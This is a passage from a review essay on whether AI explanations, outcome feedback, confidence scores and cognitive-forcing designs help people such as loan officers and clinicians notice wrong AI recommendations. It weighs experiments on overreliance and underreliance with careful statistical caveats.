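Feedback could matter because it could teach the officer which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. Suppose the bank's model is right in 80 per cent of cases. In three-quarters of them its main factor is debt, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining quarter its main factor is how long the applicant has lived at one address, and it is right only half the time. Both reasons look sensible, but if the officer learns the outcome of each case, she may notice that recommendations based on the address are no better than chance, and start to rely on her own judgement there. If she is right in 62 per cent of those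 cases, her total rises to 83 correct decisions in 100, compared with the model's 80.

She needs both explanations and feedback to do this. With explanations alone, she can sort the recommendations into two groups, but she doesn't learn which group is less accurate. If she gets only feedback, she learns that the model is right 80 per cent of the time but can't group its recommendations by explanation, so she can improve on the model only if something in the file or her own confidence helps her spot its errors. She also needs enough cases, since in a session of 30 she would see only seven or eight recommendations based on the address.

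Berger and colleagues found some direct support for this kind of learning in three datasets that recorded decisions in order. Over time, participants moved towards a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Feedback may not have caused the difference between the experiments, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. Researchers who chose to provide feedback may also have chosen easier tasks, keener participants or an AI whose strengths differed more from people's. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding other features of the studies to the analysis, and the result kept the same direction in all 12 versions. But such checks cover only what the original researchers recorded, and there were few studies to analyse.

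The evidence for the favourable combination, explanations with feedback, is particularly thin, with only 24 effect sizes. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten papers with feedback had conditions with explanations. Two of the four are by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI support outperformed both the AI and people alone, but they did just as well with a simple confidence score as with explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues found no benefit from explanations either. These experiments can therefore contribute positive synergy to the "explanations with feedback" group even if the explanations had no effect.

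An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both, or neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help much more when people also get feedback. The result might not carry over to a bank, though. Feedback teaches people best when it is quick and accurate, but a loan may take years to go bad, and a loan officer never finds out whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid.

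### What the averages hide

The averages combine very different tasks. Schemmer and colleagues found that explained advice improved on no advice by g = 0.72 when people judged text, but by only 0.01 when they judged tables of facts about a person, as a loan officer does. The figure for tables comes from just two articles, so it is weak evidence about lending. Even two text tasks can differ too much for their average to describe either one, as with the hotel and product reviews that Guo and colleagues re-analysed.

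Most participants were unlike the people who would use such systems at work. All the studies that Schemmer and colleagues pooled took place online and recruited people through platforms such as Mechanical Turk, where anyone can do small paid tasks. Berger and colleagues classify all 370 effect sizes in their re-analysis as coming from artificial laboratory or online settings, and 332 come from single-session studies. A loan officer who uses the same model for a year has time to learn how it tends to behave, which could make their decisions better or worse.

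The accuracy of the AI also differed between experiments, so an average could hide large effects in opposite directions. In the invented 100-case example, explanations that made officers accept more recommendations led to 4 more correct decisions with the stronger AI and 4.5 fewer with the weaker one. Pooling the two results would show almost no effect. Haag could not test for this because most studies either did not report the necessary measures or varied too little.

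There is some evidence that explanations affect decisions in large part by changing how often people accept the AI's advice. Of the nine articles that Schemmer and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, while two reported that people became more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Newer experiments with written explanations had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent but did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 per cent of participants who saw only the AI's prediction scored higher than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written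 to persuade.

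## When an explanation helps people notice a wrong recommendation

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the recommendation is correct. This condition could distinguish the experiments in which explanations help from those in which they do not. To be worthwhile, checking must also take less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

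### The verification argument

Suppose an AI tells a player that a maze has a valid path from entrance to exit. If the AI gives only this answer, the player can believe it, ignore it or solve the maze. Always believing the AI gives exactly the AI's accuracy, and always solving the maze gives exactly the accuracy of a person alone, so neither strategy beats both. If the AI also draws its path, the player can trace it. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right, however often the AI has been wrong before, and the player has to search only when the path fails. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

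With a check like this, even an AI that is usually wrong can help. In another of their examples, an AI labels 10 per cent of images correctly, and its explanations let people recognise every correct label. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time without help can accept those labels and label the remaining images themselves, for an overall accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent. Someone who is right half the time without help reaches 55 per cent.

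Most explanations do not give people such a check. A feature attribution describes how the model reached its answer, but a model can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason, so the reader has no cause for suspicion. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, which may lead the reader to reject it. Even a reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch to know whether the answer is right.

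Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let the reader check the AI's answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader may never reach the last sentence, where the reviewer calls the film terrible.

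For many tasks, no explanation can let people fully verify a recommendation. Whether a loan applicant will repay depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so nothing in his file can prove the answer. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees, and they expect a drawing of 90 per cent of the maze path to help almost as much as a drawing of the whole path. Similarly, the loan officer can't verify that the applicant will default, but she can check part of what the recommendation depends on, as when she found in the earlier example that his income figure was outdated.

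Some checks can also confirm a recommendation but not refute it. If the path shown crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may have another. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit is little help, because the player still has to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they did not test this.

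The argument changes which of the four premises behind the case for explanations matter most. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since a valid path through a maze is valid however the AI found it. That seems right for mazes, but when nobody can check the answer itself, as with a loan, the officer can only examine the reasons, so it matters a great deal whether those are the model's real reasons.

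Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did in five, and all five showed human-AI synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three showed synergy, but so did people who had only recommendations and confidence scores.

This striking pattern is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were public, and they had no independent measure of it. One of their five successes, a quiz experiment, is also doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote, had listed it among the experiments in which the AI would have done better alone.

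### Objections

An explanation that doesn't let someone verify a recommendation might still teach them something useful for later decisions. This happened in the earlier example of outcome feedback, where none of the explanations showed whether a particular recommendation was right. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI does well, and that people could learn new patterns from a model that contains knowledge they lack. They limit their claim to isolated decisions, so it describes most experiments well but is less complete for a loan officer who uses the same model for a year.

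Explanations can also reveal that a system is faulty. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a blemish on the scan outside the lung, the doctor learns that something is wrong with the AI, though not whether the patient has cancer. She has good reason to give the diagnosis less weight, which can improve her decision if her own judgement is better than the faulty model's. Fok and Weld acknowledge such cases but think errors this blatant are rare. Still, the case suggests that their definition is too strict, because an explanation can help the doctor without showing her whether the answer is correct.

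Another objection is that an explanation could be useful without producing synergy, for instance by saving time. When Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used highlighted words in product reviews, about three in ten of those who mentioned the highlights said the highlighting helped them read faster.

### The experiments that set the question

In most experiments before 2020, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people accept more advice would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews were positive, where the AI was right 84 per cent of the time, and answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where it was right 65 per cent of the time. The study recruited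 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Everyone with AI support saw a recommendation and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

Participants judging beer reviews were right 82 per cent of the time when working alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, and 88 per cent when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. For beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer therefore raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, opposite effects that were not visible in overall accuracy.

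Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did 5 per cent better with an explanation of its answer than with the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could spot most of these mistakes themselves. Participants learned the correct answer after every review, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be careful.

The researchers also tried to make people more suspicious when the AI's confidence was low. Whenever it fell below a threshold, the software presented the case for the second most likely answer as well. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, and may not be able to on a hard LSAT question.

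Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a reason for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that checking the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much work as doing the task. A short review is easy to judge without an explanation, and following a written argument about an LSAT question takes nearly as much thought as answering it.

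Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose an AI solves 80 per cent of mazes correctly, solving one yourself takes 10 minutes, and checking a highlighted path takes 1 minute. Someone who checks every path and solves only the mazes the AI got wrong spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes per maze. Relying on the AI takes no time but gives one wrong answer in five, so checking is worthwhile if avoiding a mistake is worth more than 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 minutes of effort. Without the path, the only way to avoid mistakes is to solve every maze, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 minutes. An explanation that takes 8 minutes to check saves no time, because the average is then 8 + 2 = 10 minutes, the same as solving every maze. Easier checking and higher stakes should therefore both reduce overreliance.

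Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On easy mazes (10 squares by 10), the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, as predicted. On hard ones (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes (25 by 25) too, but the estimated reduction was not statistically significant. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same route but did not reduce overreliance at any size, presumably because following them was slow. In a small follow-up on hard mazes, the highlight turned blue where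 the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

Higher stakes also reduced overreliance in a study of 114 people working on hard mazes, where a correct answer paid either 1 cent or 50 cents. Another 76 people chose between full pay without explanations and lower pay with them. They gave up more pay for highlighted routes on medium mazes than on easy ones. They also gave up more for a highlighted route than for written directions, but only by about 2 cents a maze.

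These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, a path that went through a wall, and few real models make mistakes that are so easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant words highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the task was too easy, since many participants just skimmed the text for the answer. This fits their theory, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If they are right, even a conclusive highlight, like the one about Einstein's birthplace, may add little when readers can find the sentence in seconds. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos says that developers have few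 techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task, and suggests that they may need to build some.

### Shapes and arguments

Recent experiments with language models have tested harder tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of university students, who earned money for each correct answer. Two used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and the third used LSAT questions.

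In the first study, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles, answering each one three times. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time before any advice, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after seeing its explanation, which was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the output. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve. The explanations didn't help students catch errors, as accuracy when the AI was wrong was 33.7 per cent both before and after the explanation. With only 27 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

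The second study gave 100 students ten difficult puzzles each. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. The 20 students without AI answered 24.6 per cent correctly, while the other four groups of 20 scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also got a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI gave to each option.

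The groups seemed to differ more in error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations that people replaced with the right answer. It was 16.2 per cent (13 of 80 cases) with written explanations and 37.5 per cent (30 of 80) with stated probabilities. This is weaker evidence that explanations hide errors than the size of the gap suggests. The test for any difference among the four groups with AI gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two groups also had different advisers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, produced the written explanations and the answers they supported, while DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, produced the probabilities. And because the researchers chose puzzles to give each condition six right answers and four wrong ones, the errors in one condition may have been easier to spot.

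On the LSAT, explanations clearly helped. Four groups of 20 students answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| Support | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
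| With stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations were 72.5 per cent accurate, significantly better than every other group, and were the only ones to beat the AI's 60 per cent. The study had no unaided group, but people working alone would probably not have done as well, since students given only the recommendation reached 48.5 per cent. The evidence on error recovery is less certain. Cohen and colleagues print exactly the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which may be a copying error, and they report follow-up comparisons between groups only for accuracy. Even with the best support, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

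Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than they suit grids of shapes, because readers have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. The written maze directions had the same drawback. Another possible reason is that the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option, including those it rejected. If students saw all of these, they could compare the options, much as the player could compare paths to all three exits. However, Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on the LSAT from explaining the two most likely answers. The puzzle and LSAT studies used different models, explanations and tasks, so these results don't show which difference mattered.

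### Evidence that people can inspect

If checking the answer is what matters, showing people the evidence could help, whether or not the system also gives reasons. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims each, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. Participants could open two documents the model had based its verdict on, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out, for example, where the documents conflicted. A control group saw the verdict and the certainty figure without an explanation.

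Participants used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People who read explanations of the verdict used 76 per cent of the correct verdicts and 39 per cent of the incorrect ones, compared with 73 and 36 per cent in the control group.

People said they used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions and the explanation in 52 per cent. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Earlier studies had found that few people click on links to outside sources, so putting the documents on the same screen probably helped. Explanations partly replaced this reading. In the control group, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with explanations. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations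 more and the documents less.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the evidence prevented overreliance. Participants also had the option to do more research, which may have made them more cautious than they would be if they had to decide on the spot. How much evidence helps also depends on how well readers can judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

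Results from experts are similar. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems in trivia tournaments. In one phase, a team gave an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Players can check such an explanation by considering whether the answer fits the clue. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, and an AI that cites clues may also be better in other ways.

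The tournament also shows that agreement with an AI can mislead people. When teams had a wrong answer and an AI had the correct one, they failed to adopt it in only 3.9 per cent of cases. But when one of the two AIs repeated the team's mistake, teams failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation and stopped checking.

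### Making people think first

An explanation that is easy to check helps only people who look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To test attention, they hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent missed it. In 45 per cent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

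Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighting the relevant data nearly doubled the time people spent on the final decision, a bar chart roughly tripled it, and a written explanation quadrupled it. People spent only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer. This helps explain why so few noticed the hidden instruction, which was in a case where the AI had agreed with everyone. It also means that people are likely to check least when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

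One attempt to solve this problem is cognitive forcing, which means designing the screen so that people have to think before they can follow the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. With ordinary support, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. With cognitive forcing, they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The analysis covered 199 people.

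When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those with ordinary support and 27 per cent for those with cognitive forcing. On this part of the task, forcing reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

Overall accuracy, however, rose only from 56 per cent with ordinary support to 57 per cent with cognitive forcing. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the recommendation was right. People caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. Whether this is an improvement depends, as in the 100-case example, on which mistakes matter more. Every group with AI support also had explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of adding cognitive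 forcing to explanations but could not isolate the effect of the explanations themselves.

Forcing designs take users more time and are less convenient. A 30-second wait on each of the loan officer's forty files would take 20 minutes of her day. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary support (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. More generally, people tended to perform best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick one that leads users to miss errors.

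The benefits were also uneven when the researchers divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary support, although they gained more from them.

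Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation is the easiest of these designs to introduce, and many experiments already do it to measure reliance. Spillner and colleagues cite a large study by Green and Chen in which deciding first improved decisions, and one by Fogliato and colleagues in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI. Less agreement helps only when the AI is wrong. Deciding first also doesn't correct mistakes that the person and the AI both make, and may strengthen them if people treat the AI's agreement as proof that their first answer was right.

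### Stated confidence and known weaknesses

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people did just as well with a confidence figure as with an explanation, and the figure is quicker to read. Some made it a rule to accept the AI's answer only when its confidence was above about 85 per cent. The fact-checkers also responded to confidence, using 63 per cent of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47 per cent of those given with low certainty.

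Confidence figures help people notice a wrong recommendation only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted the figures for the reviews to match the AI's actual accuracy, because the raw ones were unreliable. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, and the students who saw those probabilities were the least accurate of the four groups. In the trivia tournaments, when the AI and the team disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was hardly better than tossing a coin. Confidence figures are least useful when the AI is confidently wrong, so people would need an explanation or a piece of evidence to notice those errors.

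Even when the figures are informative, people may not make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the students who saw DCNet's probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5 per cent, while the students scored 60.5 per cent. The rule was better than the students at accepting the AI's right answers, but slightly worse at correcting its wrong ones.

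People can also learn in advance what kinds of case an AI handles badly. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but tends to fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. If an officer knew that the bank's model was unreliable for applicants who had recently changed jobs, she could check those files more carefully and review the rest quickly. Learning this would take some time at the start but add little to each decision. She still would not know whether a particular recommendation was wrong.

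The explanations of uncertainty in the fact-checking study had a similar purpose. They told people why the model might be unreliable on a given claim. People who read them used 32 per cent of the incorrect verdicts, compared with 36 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people found the explanations contradictory or hard to follow, perhaps because each one listed reasons both for and against the model's certainty.

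The trivia players had to discover the AIs' weaknesses for themselves. In another phase of the game, an AI could answer for the team, losing points if it was wrong, and the team could mute it for the rest of the game. Teams muted their AIs up to 30 per cent more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and together captured 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. The ninth team, which was strong without AI help, muted too readily and lost points that its AIs would have won.

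## What happens when the user is a clinician or a soldier

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public doing tasks outside any professional training. A doctor should be better able to use an explanation, because she can compare it with what she already knows. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and highlights part of a chest X-ray, she can look at the highlighted area and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, which a lay reader usually can't do. But expertise could also make her confident enough to reject recommendations that are right, and an explanation could then help just by persuading her to accept them.

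### Doctors with wrong advice

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two patients assessed without AI, was 73 per cent. For other patients they saw predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations, in the form of highlighted images, while 231 saw only the predictions.

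| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Standard AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction with explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased advice, and that gain could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The gain was similar with the standard model's advice. Bias in the model mattered far more than the presence of an explanation, and clinical training did not prevent the loss. This fits the previous section's argument about checking, since a highlighted lung shows which part of the image the model used but doesn't prove that the patient has pneumonia.

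In another experiment, in 2022, American radiologists and computer scientists compared two types of explanation. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Each physician got right advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Some saw boxes drawn around the areas that supported the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison.

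When the advice was right, physicians were correct 93 per cent of the time with boxes and 85 per cent with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 24 and 26 per cent of the time, a two-point difference that could easily be due to chance. The same X-rays appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so difficult images can't explain the drops of 69 and 59 points. The study had no unaided group, so we can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice.

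Physicians who saw the boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they were checking less. Radiologists benefited from the boxes only when the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians only when it reported high confidence. Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it shows that boxes work better than comparison images when the advice is right, but it doesn't show whether either is better than a diagnosis with no explanation.

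Doctors can also fail to notice that an AI has become unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. They can't have accepted every answer, because that would have given them a score of zero in the last block. Yet only 12.5 per cent volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

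Some of these physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 people in total, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it does not support the idea that deciding first protects doctors from a failing system. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

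### Doctors who reject right advice

In several other studies, clinicians lost more by ignoring the AI than by following it. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 125 clinicians looked for bleeding on brain scans. Each clinician read the same 50 scans in three sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Because the same people worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between groups could not hide a small effect.

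*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives more of the figures. Fifty of the participants were radiologists and 75 were trainees or physicians from other fields. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the scans. Clinicians who rejected correct advice tended to be uncertain about the case, and rejecting it reduced their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Annotations made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice and helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

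Yesil compares correct, annotated AI advice with no advice and reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy. For a clinician who would be right on 80 per cent of scans without help, that would mean being right on 88 per cent. This figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. In Yesil's direct comparison with plain predictions, which measured opinion, clinicians rated annotated advice as slightly more useful. Annotated advice did not save them a significant amount of time compared with working alone.

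The finding that underreliance caused more mistakes than overreliance also partly reflects how often the AI was right. It gave right advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Rejecting 15 per cent of the right advice would produce six mistakes, as many as accepting 60 per cent of the wrong advice. The finding is still useful to hospitals whose AI is usually right, because they have the same imbalance, but it doesn't show that clinicians are sceptical by temperament.

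Annotations on a brain scan are unusually easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI marked and often tell whether there is a bleed. If the AI misses a bleed, it leaves no mark there, and she has to search the whole scan herself. This may be why the annotations helped most where bleeding was present. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit in interviews about staging cancer (judging how far it has spread). One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but not the reasoning behind the overall stage.

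Underreliance is common in other parts of medicine too. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. The participants decided first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more frequent and more damaging than following bad advice.

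Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists made two errors when using AI, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they failed to allow for the overlap between the two, an error called correlation neglect. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing would reduce the first error but could worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

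### Separating the explanation from the advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three had help from GPT-4, now an old model. Of those three, one group saw a short answer, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

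Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its short answer. The longer explanations may not account for all of this gain, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses. It was right on 80 per cent of the cases in that format and 75 per cent in the short one.

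Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. In cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the short answer, a difference that was not significant. They point out that this check drops the cases where the format mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. The explanation may therefore have helped, but by less than 7 points.

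Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent with the short answer. They followed a wrong first choice far more often, in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, when GPT-4 gave a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That is a particular risk in diagnosis because the list may not include the right answer, whereas the options on a multiple-choice test like the LSAT, where explaining every option may have helped students, always do.

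*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports the trial with the most prominent claims about expertise. In it, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and gave up to three diagnoses for each one. All saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written rationale from a language model.

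Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The prediction raised this by about 26 percentage points without an explanation and by about 18 points with a written rationale. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but an 8-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations measurably improved on the prediction alone.

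Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and they describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall" against the AI's mistakes. This interpretation is doubtful, because the physicians' accuracy started at around 11.5 per cent and could not fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but her score stays the same. Medical students were more likely than physicians to be "deferential", but this is weak evidence for a firewall. Xu and colleagues count people as deferential if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases, so someone who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong would also count.

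These results show underreliance more clearly than overreliance. The AI was right in about 80 per cent of cases. Even with its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 33 per cent, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60 per cent. They would have done much better by copying the AI's prediction every time, so following bad advice was not their main problem in this task. The results don't show that doctors should defer to such a system in practice, because researchers had set the AI's accuracy by choosing the images, and the physicians had no medical history or examination to go on.

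Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when it came with a written rationale. Their final accuracy was about the same when they formed their own view first.

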